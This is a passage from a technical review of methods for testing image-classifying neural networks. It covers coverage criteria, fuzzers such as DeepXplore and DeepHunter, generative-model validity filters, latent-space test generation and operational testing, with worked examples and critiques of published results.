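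$$\mathrm{NC}(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\exists x\in T,\ out(n,x)>t\}|}{|N|}$$

The analogy with code coverage depends on each neuron having learned its own rule, so that an idle neuron is like a line of code that never ran. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, Pei and colleagues found that two images of the same digit shared about 74 of their 84 active neurons, while images of different digits shared 46. This shows that activity varies with content, but it does not show that each neuron has learned its own rule.

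Their own example shows that neuron coverage can miss errors that occur only when certain neurons activate together. They imagine a network that mistakes a clown for a car when its neuron for noses and its neuron for red both activate. An ordinary face activates the first and a red car activates the second, so two everyday pictures cover both neurons without testing the combination that causes the error.

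### Coverage in a network of four neurons

Suppose a two-pixel camera films a machine whose lamp lights up on either the left or the right. The left pixel has brightness $a$ and the right one $b$, both between 0 and 1. The network has four ReLU neurons, and the threshold is 0.

| Picture $(a,b)$ | $a-b$ | $b-a$ | $a+b-1$ | $a+b-1.8$ | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on the left (0.9, 0.2) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 50% |
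| Lamp on the right (0.3, 0.8) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 75% |
| Both sides white (0.95, 0.95) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100% |

The second and third pictures each add 25 points to neuron coverage. But the machine never lights both sides, so the camera would capture the third picture only because of a fault or a stray reflection. Neuron coverage doesn't account for how often an input occurs, and the last neurons activated in testing are likely to be those that ordinary inputs rarely activate.

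Two refinements use the training data as a reference. K-multisection coverage divides the range of each neuron's output during training into $k$ equal sections and counts the sections that the tests hit. If $a-b$ ranged from 0 to 0.8 in training and $k$ is 4, the three pictures hit the lowest and highest of that neuron's four sections. Boundary coverage gives each neuron two targets, one above its training maximum and one below its training minimum, and counts the targets that the tests hit. A lamp bright enough to give 0.95 would hit the upper target. No input can hit the lower target, because a ReLU neuron's output cannot go below 0.

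*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) measured the coverage that standard test sets achieve on four classifiers of digits and small photographs. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 was between 91% and 100%, k-multisection coverage with ten sections was between 85% and 99%, and boundary coverage was between 0.6% and 5.6%. The first two metrics therefore leave little room for improvement, while raising boundary coverage requires inputs that push neuron activations outside the range seen in training.

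Surprise adequacy goes further in that direction. Kim and colleagues proposed it on the idea that good tests should surprise a model, given what it saw in training. One version fits a density $\hat f$ to the activations of the training examples, by placing a small bump at each of them and adding up the bumps. The surprise of an input with activations $\alpha(x)$ is then

$$-\log \hat f(\alpha(x))$$

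Another version of surprise takes the distance from $x$ to the nearest training example with the same predicted label and divides it by the distance from that example to the nearest one with a different label. Surprise coverage splits the range of surprise values into intervals and counts how many the tests hit.

A test set that covers every interval includes some unsurprising inputs, but a search guided by surprise is more strongly biased towards surprising ones. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026), a comparison of coverage-guided test generators, keeps an altered image if it is more surprising than the image it came from. With the density version, the search therefore moves step by step towards inputs that are less likely given the training data. If the training data resemble real use, it also moves away from the inputs where $Op(x)$ is high. This can be a sensible way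 to look for errors, but the realism of the tests then depends entirely on the changes that the tool permits.

### DeepXplore's search for disagreement

DeepXplore takes several models trained for the same task and an unlabelled seed that they all give the label $c$. It picks one model $j$ at random and a neuron $n$ that no test has activated yet, then changes the seed by gradient ascent to increase

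$$\sum_{k\ne j}F_k(x)[c]-\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]+\lambda_2f_n(x)$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that model $k$ assigns to $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of the idle neuron. The sum keeps the other models at their original label, the middle term drives model $j$ away from it, and the last term activates the neuron. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the three terms. The search on a seed ends when the models disagree. In one case, a slightly darker photograph of a bend made a driving network steer right, into the guardrail, instead of left.

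Disagreement between models can reveal errors without anyone labelling the pictures, which gets around the oracle problem. If a picture has one correct label and two models give different ones, at least one of them is wrong. The method misses errors that all the models share. It is also unreliable on pictures that nobody could label, where disagreement is not evidence of an error.

To keep the pictures realistic, Pei and colleagues restrict each gradient step to certain kinds of change. Their lighting rule brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount. A second rule confines all changes to a single rectangle, to imitate something blocking part of the lens. A third allows only several small dark patches, to imitate dirt.

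The lighting rule usually keeps the label correct, because shapes stay visible until the picture is nearly black or white. Its changes are also somewhat likely in operation, since every outdoor camera is used in dim and bright light, although a real change of light also moves shadows. The rectangle is less realistic than it sounds, because the program can change the pixels inside it however the gradient indicates, which produces a computed pattern that no leaf or finger would show. The dark patches are closer to a real fault, but dirt on a lens is out of focus and doesn't form sharp squares.

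For Android apps, the program may add entries to the manifest, the file that declares an app's components and permissions, but may not remove any, so that the app keeps working.

None of the image rules limits the total change. The published algorithm keeps changing the image until the models disagree, limited only by the range of pixel values, so it is unclear whether the resulting images are still valid. Using only the lighting rule and 2,000 seeds per run, Pei and colleagues found between 1,969 and 1,996 disagreements for the three ImageNet classifiers. This yield of nearly one per seed is high, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how dark or bright the images had become.

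### Fuzzing with TensorFuzz, DeepHunter and DeepTest

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. The most successful fuzzers for ordinary software keep any altered input that reaches new code and alter it again. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, adapted this loop to neural networks:

1. Choose an input from a collection that at first holds only seeds.
2. Mutate it, that is, change it at random.
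3. Run the model on the mutant and record the activations.
4. Report the mutant if it triggers the fault that the tester is looking for.
5. Add the mutant to the collection if its activations are new.

TensorFuzz counts a mutated input as new if its activations are more than a set distance from the most similar activations seen so far. Comparing the activations of only the last layer or two is often enough. Odena and Goodfellow chose this test over neuron coverage because earlier work had found that 25 random MNIST images brought coverage close to 100%.

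TensorFuzz mutates images by adding random noise, and the tester can require every mutant to stay within a chosen $L_\infty$ distance of its original seed. This limit preserves the correct label as well as any norm ball does. Without it, TensorFuzz guarantees only the right image size and pixel range, and noise accumulates because the program is more likely to mutate inputs it added recently. After a hundred rounds of noise with a standard deviation of 2 brightness steps, the total noise has a standard deviation of about 20. With or without the limit, nothing makes the noise resemble that of any particular camera.

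Some faults, however, don't depend on the label. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately careless loss formula and looked for inputs that made the computation return "not a number". No MNIST image did, but TensorFuzz quickly found inputs that did. This result is a fault whatever the image shows, so it hardly matters whether the input looks natural or keeps its original label. The remaining question is how likely a real input is to trigger the fault.

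DeepHunter replaces plain noise with nine kinds of change. According to Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, four of them alter contrast, brightness, individual pixels or noise, and the other five shift, scale, shear, rotate or blur the image. DeepHunter also spreads its effort more widely than TensorFuzz. The probability of choosing an image that the program has already mutated $g$ times is

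$$P=1-\frac{g}{\gamma}$$

until it reaches a fixed minimum. With $\gamma=20$, an image that has had ten turns is half as likely to get another as a fresh one.

Slightly tilted or blurred images are natural, unlike FGSM noise, and cameras produce many of them. The original label stays correct only if the changes are moderate, since rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9. Fuzzers have commonly discarded mutants that exceed a limit on the number of altered pixels or on the largest alteration. Choosing a blur or tilt from a preset range still does not show how often the camera produces that amount in operation.

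Tian and colleagues built DeepTest to test the neural networks that steer self-driving cars. It alters road photographs to imitate the effects of weather and cameras, such as rain, fog, blur and shear, and uses neuron coverage to guide which changes it makes. The exact steering angle for an altered photograph is unknown, so DeepTest relies on metamorphic testing, in which the tester specifies how two outputs should be related. In this case, the angle for the altered photograph should stay close to the angle for the original.

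Of these tools, DeepTest addresses operational likelihood most directly, because it simulates rain and fog, which cars do encounter. But the rule about steering angles holds only while the road stays visible, and artificial weather can look wrong even then. Haze spread evenly over a photograph, for example, doesn't thicken with distance as real fog does. To estimate a failure rate, a tester would also need to know how often each density of fog occurs on the car's routes.

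### Whether higher coverage makes better tests

All these tools assume that tests with higher coverage are better tests. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined this assumption on 100 models. They trained 25 classifiers on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and retrained each one separately on the results of attacking it with FGSM, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner, which gave 75 more. They then computed eight coverage criteria and two measures of robustness: the Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the output can change as the input changes, and the CLEVER score, which estimates how far an input must move before its label can change. The work, which included other metrics, took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

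Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER robustness score (Kendall's $\tau$ between −0.16 and −0.29). If there are no ties, this means the model with higher coverage was less robust in 58% to 65% of pairwise comparisons. Coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive result was weak, for a version of boundary coverage on CIFAR-10. The gain in coverage from adding adversarial examples to the tests also did not predict the gain in robustness from retraining.

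These findings are evidence against using coverage to grade models. They are weaker evidence about using it to generate tests, because the first comparison used the same test images for all models on a dataset. It tested whether models in which more neurons activate are more robust, but a tester wants to know whether one set of tests reveals more about a given model than another. Both robustness measures also consider small changes in any direction, so they provide little evidence about how a model handles fog or dirt.

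In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) added a term that rewarded higher neuron coverage to existing attacks, including PGD. Yang, Shi and colleagues report that this term made PGD worse at finding adversarial examples. Harel-Canada and colleagues also concluded that higher coverage made the inputs less natural. Some loss of success is to be expected when a search has two goals. The loss of naturalness weakens the case for coverage more, and it fits the toy network, where the last neuron responds only to a picture that the machine never produces.

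Yang, Shi and colleagues ran the best-controlled test of the premise. They used DeepHunter to make images that a model got wrong and split them into those that raised coverage and those that did not. Both groups came from the same kinds of change, so they were meant to differ only in coverage. They retrained models on each group and compared the results on eleven measures, including the error rate under attack and the size of the change that an attack needed. None of the differences was statistically significant, with $p$-values from 0.079 to 0.487. The test could have missed a small benefit but would probably have detected a large one.

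They also confirmed an earlier finding that PGD exposes more failures than DeepHunter, and found that FGSM does too. A tester can learn little about realism from this comparison, because PGD can choose the worst of all patterns in the ball, while DeepHunter tries random blurs and tilts. PGD should therefore find more failures even if DeepHunter's are the ones that users will meet. More usefully, they found that training against gradient attacks lowered accuracy on DeepHunter's images. The two methods evidently find different faults, and repairing one kind can make the other worse.

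### The reply that coverage promotes diversity

Pei and colleagues anticipated the objection about the number of failures. They argue that anyone can turn one failure into hundreds by changing a few pixels, so testers should look for failures with different causes, and the coverage term is meant to find them. This principle is sound, because fifty distinct faults are more useful to an engineer than a thousand copies of one.

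Their evidence for it is much weaker. They ran DeepXplore on 2,000 MNIST seeds with and without the coverage term, three times each:

| Run | Disagreements without / with the term | Neuron coverage | "Diversity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 / 776 | 69.4% / 70.6% | 237.9 / 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 / 680 | 66.7% / 67.8% | 194.6 / 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 / 658 | 68.9% / 70.2% | 170.8 / 182.7 |

The last column is the average $L_1$ distance, the sum of all pixel changes, between the generated images and their seeds. Two identical images far from their seed would score as highly as two different images equally far from it. This experiment used only the lighting rule, so a larger distance means a larger change in brightness. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the average change per pixel in the first run grew from 0.30 to 0.36. These numbers could therefore also be evidence that the coverage term makes tests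 less realistic.

The choice of seeds provides better evidence that diversity matters. Vekariya and colleagues compared three ways of choosing seeds on four datasets. On average, TensorFuzz's method found errors from 7% of the available seeds, DeepHunter's from 65%, and a new method that sets each seed aside after about 100 mutations from 78%. Retraining models on the images from TensorFuzz's method reduced accuracy on ordinary test images by 21 percentage points on average, and by 43 on CIFAR-100. Retraining on images from the other two methods mostly left accuracy about the same. The narrow set of seeds evidently distorted what the models learned.

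### How recent work checks its inputs

Research on coverage has continued despite the negative results. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 studies and still lists the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge. It defines an error as a departure from the expected output under particular task specifications and operational conditions. None of the coverage criteria described above includes information about those conditions, so a separate check has to supply it.

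The usual check is how close the altered image stays to the seed. Dong and colleagues and Yang, Shi and colleagues both compute structural similarity and average distortion. The latter do so because a large alteration can turn an image into unrealistic input, and then the failure may not be the model's fault. But a limit on distance also rejects images with added fog, so Vekariya and colleagues dropped such limits. Their fuzzer applies fog, rain, motion blur, brightness changes and similar effects, and it can mutate the results again.

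This choice removes the only automatic safeguard for an image's label, so a person has to check that the label still fits. Vekariya and colleagues publish a validity assessment of a sample along with their data, and they show a house number 6 that people can still read but the model classifies as a 5. They avoided CIFAR-10 because its low resolution and ambiguous labels make altered images hard for people to recognise. But the CIFAR-100 images they used instead have the same resolution, 32 by 32 pixels, and account for 923,289 of their 1.5 million errors.

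In the classifier's last layer, the misclassified images that the fuzzer found lay 1.8 to 3.5 times as far from the centre of their true class as ordinary test images did. This may overstate how unusual the images are, because the comparison is partly circular. The fuzzer kept them because the model got them wrong, and the last layer determines the label, so they would probably lie far from the right class even if they looked ordinary.

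The fuzzer achieved similar coverage and similar gains from retraining with all seven coverage criteria, which ranged from plain neuron coverage to three kinds of surprise. The slowest criterion took more than 52 hours on average and the fastest about two, so Vekariya and colleagues recommend the faster ones. Given these results, the weather effects and the spread of seeds may explain most of what the fuzzer achieved, with coverage adding little. The obvious control would be a fuzzer that kept mutants at random, but all 84 configurations used coverage (seven criteria, three ways of choosing seeds and four datasets).

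## Tests generated from a learned model of the data

When a fuzzer adds fog and blur to images, a person has to check whether each image still makes sense. Several groups have tried to automate part of this check by training a generative model on the same kind of data as the classifier. Testers use the model to score tests made by another tool, so that they can discard those that look unlike the training data. They also use it to generate tests, and then search for errors only among the images it can produce.

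### Filtering out unusual tests

The title of a 2020 paper by Berend and colleagues, *Cats Are Not Fish*, sums up the argument for filtering. There is no reason to expect a classifier to work on inputs unlike any of the examples it learned from. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs has to label a fish as one or the other, and this error is not evidence that it classifies cats badly.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, built a filter from a variational autoencoder (VAE). Later papers call it DAIV. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a probability distribution over latent vectors, and the program draws a vector $z$ from it. From $z$, the decoder computes a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$ for each pixel. The image's score is the probability density of its actual pixel values under these bell curves:

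$$\log p(x\mid z)=\sum_i\log\mathcal N(x_i;\mu_i,\sigma_i^2)$$

A VAE trained on digits can rebuild a new digit closely but not a shoe, so the digit gets a high score and the shoe gets a low one. SelfOracle, which Stocco and colleagues designed to predict when a self-driving system will misbehave, also relies on how badly an autoencoder rebuilds an image.

The tester still has to decide how low a score is too low. Dola and colleagues chose a second dataset to represent invalid inputs, with images of the same size but unrelated content. For handwritten digits they used pictures of clothing, and for house numbers they used the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. They scored both datasets, tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure:

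$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of rejected images that come from the second dataset, and $R$ is the share of the second dataset that the filter rejects. The digit filter reached 0.99. It wrongly rejected 0.3% of real digits and accepted 1.4% of the clothing images. The house-number filter reached 0.94.

They then applied the filters to tests from three tools, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. Like DeepXplore, DLFuzz follows gradients to raise neuron coverage, but it stays close to the seed. DeepConcolic combines symbolic reasoning with runs of the network to activate chosen neurons. On average, the filters rejected 42% of the tests. They rejected every test from DeepConcolic, though that tool started from only one seed.

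Rejection rates varied widely around the average. On the four MNIST classifiers, the filter rejected more than 90% of the tests in which DeepXplore altered a rectangle, but less than 1% of those in which it added small dark patches. MNIST digits are white on black, so a dark patch can only erase part of a stroke, which probably explains why these tests looked ordinary. With DeepXplore's lighting rule, the filter rejected 94% of the tests for one classifier, 63% for another and less than 1% for the other two.

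### How the threshold fails

A threshold that separates digits from clothing may not separate good digits from damaged ones. If digits and clothing get very different scores, almost any threshold in the gap between them gives a high F-measure. Generated tests may score inside that gap, and then the share that the filter rejects depends on where in the gap the threshold lies.

Dola and colleagues checked how much the choice of generative model mattered by repeating the analysis with PixelCNN++, which predicts pixels from their neighbours. Its filter had the same F-measure on digits as the VAE filter, 0.99, but it rejected every DLFuzz test for all four digit classifiers. The VAE filter had rejected 36% to 46% for three of them and less than 1% for the fourth. Both filters distinguish digits from clothing almost perfectly, but this evidently did not predict how many slightly altered digits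 each would reject.

A more basic failure is that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher densities to images of house numbers than to the animals and vehicles it was trained on. No density threshold can then accept the CIFAR-10 images and reject the house numbers, so Dola and colleagues did not test on CIFAR-10.

"Invalid" in their results therefore means "unlikely according to this model". A VAE trained on digits with black backgrounds may give a low score to a digit on a grey background, even though many people could still read it and would in that sense consider it valid. The 42% is good evidence that the older tools often leave the training distribution, but it does not measure how many of their tests people would find meaningless. Huang and colleagues suggest calling this approach "out-of-distribution-aware" testing, because a filter only flags outliers and otherwise ignores how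 the data are distributed.

The filters also give another reason to distrust neuron coverage, which seems to depend little on whether a test looks like the data. In 72% of comparisons across networks, tools and coverage criteria, rejected tests covered at least as much as accepted ones. Some of this may be due to unequal numbers of tests. When Dola and colleagues compared the first 100 accepted and the first 100 rejected DeepXplore tests on a small network, coverage was 69% for the accepted tests and 67% for the rejected ones.

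### Putting the filter into the search

A tester can add the VAE's score to the objective instead of discarding tests afterwards, so that gradient ascent searches for inputs that cause an error and also look ordinary. Dola and colleagues did this with DeepXplore. With 200 seeds per classifier, the number of accepted tests rose 5.6-fold for digits and 1.6-fold for house numbers. The average time per accepted test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes.

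These gains are partly circular, since Dola and colleagues used the same VAE to guide the search and to judge the results. The combined objective also has the form that Carlini and Wagner used to evade detectors. A search that tries to raise a VAE's score may find ordinary digits or inputs that exploit flaws in the VAE. Judging the new tests with PixelCNN++ would have helped to distinguish the two, but Dola and colleagues applied that second check only to the older tools.

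They also suggest putting the filter into the finished system, where it would return an error message for any unusual input instead of passing it to the classifier. The rejected tests would then be irrelevant to the classifier, but the tester would have to test the filter as well, on a much wider range of inputs. Without the filter in the product, the classifier still labels unusual images, so discarding them from the test set does not protect the user.

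### Searching a latent space

The other approach searches among latent vectors and uses the generative model to turn each one into an image. Zhao, Dua and Singh proposed an early version in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017). They train a GAN generator $G$, which turns a latent vector into an input, and an inverter $I$, which estimates the latent vector of a given input. The search then looks for

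$$\min_z\|z-I(x)\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(G(z))\ne f(x)$$

Zhao, Dua and Singh's method starts at the seed's latent vector $I(x)$, adds short random vectors to it, decodes the results and runs the model on them to get their labels. If no label has changed, it draws longer random vectors. Once some labels change, it returns the example with a changed label whose latent vector is closest to the seed's. The method needs only the model's predicted labels, and they also applied it to text.

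This is a minimum-distance attack like Carlini and Wagner's, but it measures distance between latent features instead of pixels. Every candidate image comes from the generator, which has learned to produce digits rather than speckled noise. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the changes to handwritten digits appeared around the relevant features, whereas ordinary attacks put noise anywhere in the image.

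*SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) uses a VAE and a genetic algorithm for the same purpose. It perturbs the seed's latent vector to make a population, discards images whose label has not changed, and favours those closest to the seed in latent space. It makes new candidates by joining the first part of one parent's vector to the last part of another's and adding a little noise.

They also showed how much the choice of search space matters. Starting from random points, they searched for an image with a chosen surprise value, once by changing pixels and once by changing latent features. The two searches met the objective about equally well, but the pixel search produced an image that looked like static, while the latent search produced one that looked like a digit. This is an illustration more than a measurement, because they present only one pair of images.

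The search can also do without a seed. Song, Kushman and Shu (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, generate images from scratch with a GAN that takes the desired class as an extra input. In the notation of *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020), the unrestricted adversarial examples are

$$A_u=\{x\in\mathcal O\mid f(x)\ne o(x)\}$$

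where $\mathcal O$ is the set of images under consideration and $o(x)$ is the label that an oracle would give. No norm ball appears in this definition. The program asks the GAN for, say, a 7 and searches for a latent vector whose image the model labels as something else. Song and colleagues used people to confirm that the images belonged to the requested class. The images got past models with strong adversarial training and even models with proven robustness, which is unsurprising, because those proofs cover only small changes to a given image.

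Dunn and colleagues (2021) also give the class to the generator and look for faults by perturbing features, which can change an object's pose or colour as a whole. To keep the images realistic, they limit every number in the latent vector to the range seen during training. This limit can still allow vectors unlike those used in training. For example, one commonly tested GAN has 100 latent features. If each is drawn from a standard bell curve, the vector's length is almost always between 8 and 12. If the tool only keeps each number between −3 and 3, the search may reach a vector of length 30, which the generator would practically never have received in training.

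### How a 7 becomes a 1

Suppose that in a dataset of digits, 7s and 1s differ only in the length of the top stroke. The stroke averages 14 pixels in a 7 and 4 pixels in a 1, both with a standard deviation of 2, and the two digits are equally common. The best classifier labels a digit 7 if its stroke is longer than 9 pixels. Suppose the model under test uses this rule, and a latent search starts from a 7 and gradually shortens the stroke.

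| Stroke length | Density relative to the seed | Chance that the writer meant a 7 | Model's label | Tool's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 pixels (seed) | 100% | over 99.9% | 7 | correct |
| 10 pixels | 17% | 92% | 7 | correct |
| 8 pixels | 17% | 8% | 1 | error |
| 5 pixels | 100% | under 0.1% | 1 | error |

The seed was a 7, so the tool counts any other label as wrong and reports two errors. But the last image is an ordinary 1, and the model labels it correctly. The image is also exactly as typical of the data as the seed. A generative model can estimate how common an image is among all digits, but that estimate doesn't indicate which digit the image shows.

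A filter makes the situation worse in one respect. The images with the most doubtful labels have a stroke of about 9 pixels and only 10% of the seed's density. A strict threshold removes these and keeps the clear 1, so the false errors that pass the filter most easily are those where the label has changed completely.

Choosing the smallest latent change has the opposite effect. The search stops just below 9 pixels, where people would split about evenly on the label. Sinvad's published example is an image that could be a 4 or a 9, and Kang and colleagues set out to make images whose class is "unclear even to humans". A tester can use such an image to locate the model's decision boundary, but not to show that the model made an error, because the image has no correct label.

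They still found a good use for these searches. They mislabelled a growing share of 0s and 1s in the training data and retrained the classifier each time. Sinvad's success rate at turning one digit into the other, as judged by the classifier, rose sooner than the error rate on the ordinary test set. An ambiguous image may be more useful than a clear one for diagnosing a blurred boundary between two classes.

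Limiting latent distance doesn't solve the labelling problem in general. Tramèr and colleagues' argument about distances implies that a latent distance that always kept the true label would amount to a perfect classifier. Conditioning a GAN on the label 7 doesn't solve the problem either, because the GAN can generate a bad 7. A search for images that the model under test doesn't classify as 7s will find these bad images as readily as the model's mistakes.

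DeepJanus, by Riccio and Tonella (2020), replaces the learned latent space with an explicit model of the input. It represents a handwritten digit by control points, as a vector graphics program does, then moves the points and redraws the digit. It looks for pairs of similar inputs on either side of the frontier between correct and incorrect behaviour. The tester can see what each change does and can forbid some changes, for instance by keeping the length of a 7's top stroke fixed. Without such a rule, DeepJanus could also shorten the stroke. Someone also has to write the input model, which is practical for pen strokes but hardly practical for photographs of objects such as teddy bears.

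### Measured validity and cost

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared VAEs, GANs and diffusion models inside the same genetic search. For each combination of generator and task, they made 100 seeds and kept those that the classifier labelled as expected. The search then tried to lower

$$\sigma_{\text{expected}}(x)-\max_{i\neq\text{expected}}\sigma_i(x)$$

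where $\sigma_i(x)$ is the model's probability for label $i$. A negative value means that the label has changed. Each generation had 25 latent vectors, and the search could run for 250 generations. If a generation brought no improvement, the program doubled the size of the random changes.

Two people then judged each misclassified image. The table gives the results for the larger of two initial step sizes. The first number in each cell counts the images that both judges accepted as valid and that kept the intended label, and the second counts all the errors the tool reported.

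| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN house numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

In total, people confirmed 363 of the 1,104 errors the tools reported, or 33%. The true share may be slightly higher, because images did not count as valid if the judges disagreed about them.

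The causes differ by task. Only 23% to 39% of the misclassified house numbers were valid, so most of the loss there came from images that people could not read or could not agree on. Most of the GAN's teddy bear images showed something recognisable (71 of 85 were valid), but only 23 of these kept their label. Similarly, 73 of the VAE's digits were valid, but only 36 still showed the intended digit. The other valid digits are real cases of the problem with the 7 and the 1.

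Diffusion models did best on CIFAR-10 and on pizzas, and badly on both kinds of digits. Maryam and colleagues suggest that simple greyscale images are a poor fit for a model trained on colour pictures. Their search also tied altered images less closely to the text prompt than it tied the seeds, so some altered images may have lost their original label. They found no clear evidence that larger steps reduce validity or change more labels. The diffusion model's house numbers are an exception, with 15 confirmed errors out of 66 at the smaller step size and 4 out of 95 at the larger one.

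Diffusion models are slow because they denoise an image in many steps. A CIFAR-10 image took 1.9 seconds with the diffusion model and 0.0017 seconds with the GAN. Multiplying these times by the number of images in an average search gives about 11 minutes of drawing for each reported error with the diffusion model, and about one second with the GAN. Each confirmed error then costs roughly 26 minutes against 15 seconds. But a person has to look at about 14 of the GAN's images to find one real error, and at only two or three of the diffusion model's. Which is cheaper depends on whether the tester is shorter of computing time or of people. (These estimates assume that the program draws images one at a time.)

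Preparing a diffusion model can, however, take less time than training a GAN. The ImageNet GAN took 15 days to train on one graphics card. Maryam and colleagues adapted an existing diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, to each of two ImageNet classes, which took half an hour.

Later work tries to get more control over the diffusion model. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, present a method called HyNeA. It first draws an image from random noise and checks that the classifier recognises it. Then it attaches an auxiliary network to the diffusion model and adjusts this network's weights by gradient descent, separately for each test, to minimise

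$$\|x'-x\|_2+L(x',t)$$

where $x$ is the first image, $x'$ the altered one and $t$ a chosen wrong label. This is close to the Carlini-Wagner objective. The difference is that the gradient cannot change pixels directly and has to act through the diffusion model, which makes speckle harder to produce. It is not impossible, because the objective contains no term for how likely the image is, and Weissl and colleagues found that large learning rates visibly damaged the images.

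On ten ImageNet classes, the study's human judges found that 79% of HyNeA's tests kept their label, compared with 46% for GIFTbench, apparently the diffusion-based generator of Maryam and colleagues, and 29% for Mimicry, which blends the latent vectors of two classes. Mimicry's low score is unsurprising, because blending two classes can easily turn an image of one into an image of the other, such as a 7 into a 1. HyNeA took 64 to 98 seconds per test on average, depending on the classifier, and GIFTbench took 190 to 213.

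The comparison comes from HyNeA's developers and is small. About twenty people judged the images, and GIFTbench supported only two of the ten classes, so its score depends on four images. In the larger benchmark by Maryam and colleagues, 68% of the diffusion model's errors on those two classes were real. Weissl and colleagues also replaced Mimicry's objectives with their own. HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is large enough to be credible, but it is too early to say how much better HyNeA is than other diffusion-based tools.

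Some comparisons still don't include human judgment. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) rates Sinvad and three other tools by how many faults they find, how often they succeed, how similar the images look to their seeds and how large the changes are. None of these measures would show that a 7 had become a good image of a 1.

### Whether typical images are likely in use

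A test input's closeness to the training data indicates how likely the input is to occur in operation only if the generative model matches the training data and those data match real use.

The seeds in the benchmark by Maryam and colleagues allow a rough check of whether the generators match the data. Their digit classifier was 99.5% accurate on its training data, so it should mislabel about one in 200 generated digits if they match that data. It mislabelled 13 of the diffusion model's 100 digits, and nearly all of those 13 are presumably poor images of the intended digit. The CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 87% of the diffusion model's images as expected, close to its 86.4% accuracy on its training data. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a generator could get the same result with a different mixture of easy and hard images.

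A high density is also a poor sign that an image is typical. Sinvad's latent space for digits has 400 features, each roughly following a standard bell curve. The density is highest where all 400 are zero, about $10^{87}$ times as high as at a typical point. Yet almost no digit has a latent vector near zero, because it would have to be average in every feature. A method that searches for higher density therefore moves towards bland, average images. StyleGAN, a widely used image generator, has a setting called truncation that pulls latent vectors towards the average. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) studies how truncation affects the validity and diversity of tests and the number of faults they reveal.

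The mismatch between training data and use is harder to repair. If only the class frequencies differ, a tester can use a conditional generator to produce each class in the right proportion. But a generator can't supply conditions missing from its training data, and a filter trained on the same data rejects images that show them. Suppose a road-sign classifier was trained on clear photographs, but 10% of the images it receives in use are foggy. If it misclassifies 1% of the clear images and 20% of the foggy ones, foggy images account for 69% of its errors, and the filter would discard every test image that could reveal those errors.

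Dola and colleagues could fairly answer that the developers never trained the classifier for fog. This is a good reason to collect foggy photographs, and it means a rejected test is informative about the training data, even if not about the classifier's skill. The error matters equally to the driver whether the classifier or its training data is at fault.

Even if a generator matched real use perfectly, the errors found by a search would not be representative of those users meet. The search moves each latent vector until the label changes, so it finds an error whether such errors are common or extremely rare. Maryam and colleagues' program also discards any seed that the classifier gets wrong before the search starts. With a perfect generator, these discarded seeds would be the only errors in the procedure that occurred as often as they do in real use.

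## Testing weighted by expected use

Zhao and colleagues want testers to look for operational adversarial examples, which are those with a relatively high chance of occurring in future use. They consider this a stricter requirement than naturalness, since an image of a snowy road can look natural but be irrelevant to a bus that only runs in Singapore. The definition excludes deliberate attacks, so it doesn't consider whether an attack is feasible.

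Their 2021 paper sets out a plan but reports no experiments. The tester estimates the operational profile, picks seeds from regions where inputs are common and errors are likely, searches around each seed for natural-looking inputs that the model gets wrong, retrains the model on them, and measures its reliability. The tester repeats this with new seeds until the model is reliable enough.

Zhao and colleagues include naturalness in their plan because nobody can estimate the probability of every single image. At best, a tester can estimate how often inputs from a small region occur, so the plan uses naturalness as a substitute for the probabilities inside that region. This is risky because an image with invisible noise still looks natural, however improbable it is. Even if the profile directs the search to the right region, the search may still select the least likely inputs there.

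### Drawing tests from real use

Operational testing follows the profile most directly. The tester draws inputs at random from those the system receives, obtains the correct labels and counts the model's errors. These errors are realistic because the inputs come from actual use, but there are few of them. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) tested a classifier with 99.05% accuracy on repeated samples of 200 images from the 10,000 in the MNIST test set, which stood in for real use. They found an average of 1.9 errors per sample. When they used smaller samples, 18 of 30 contained no errors, and a tester relying on any of those 18 would have reported a perfect classifier.

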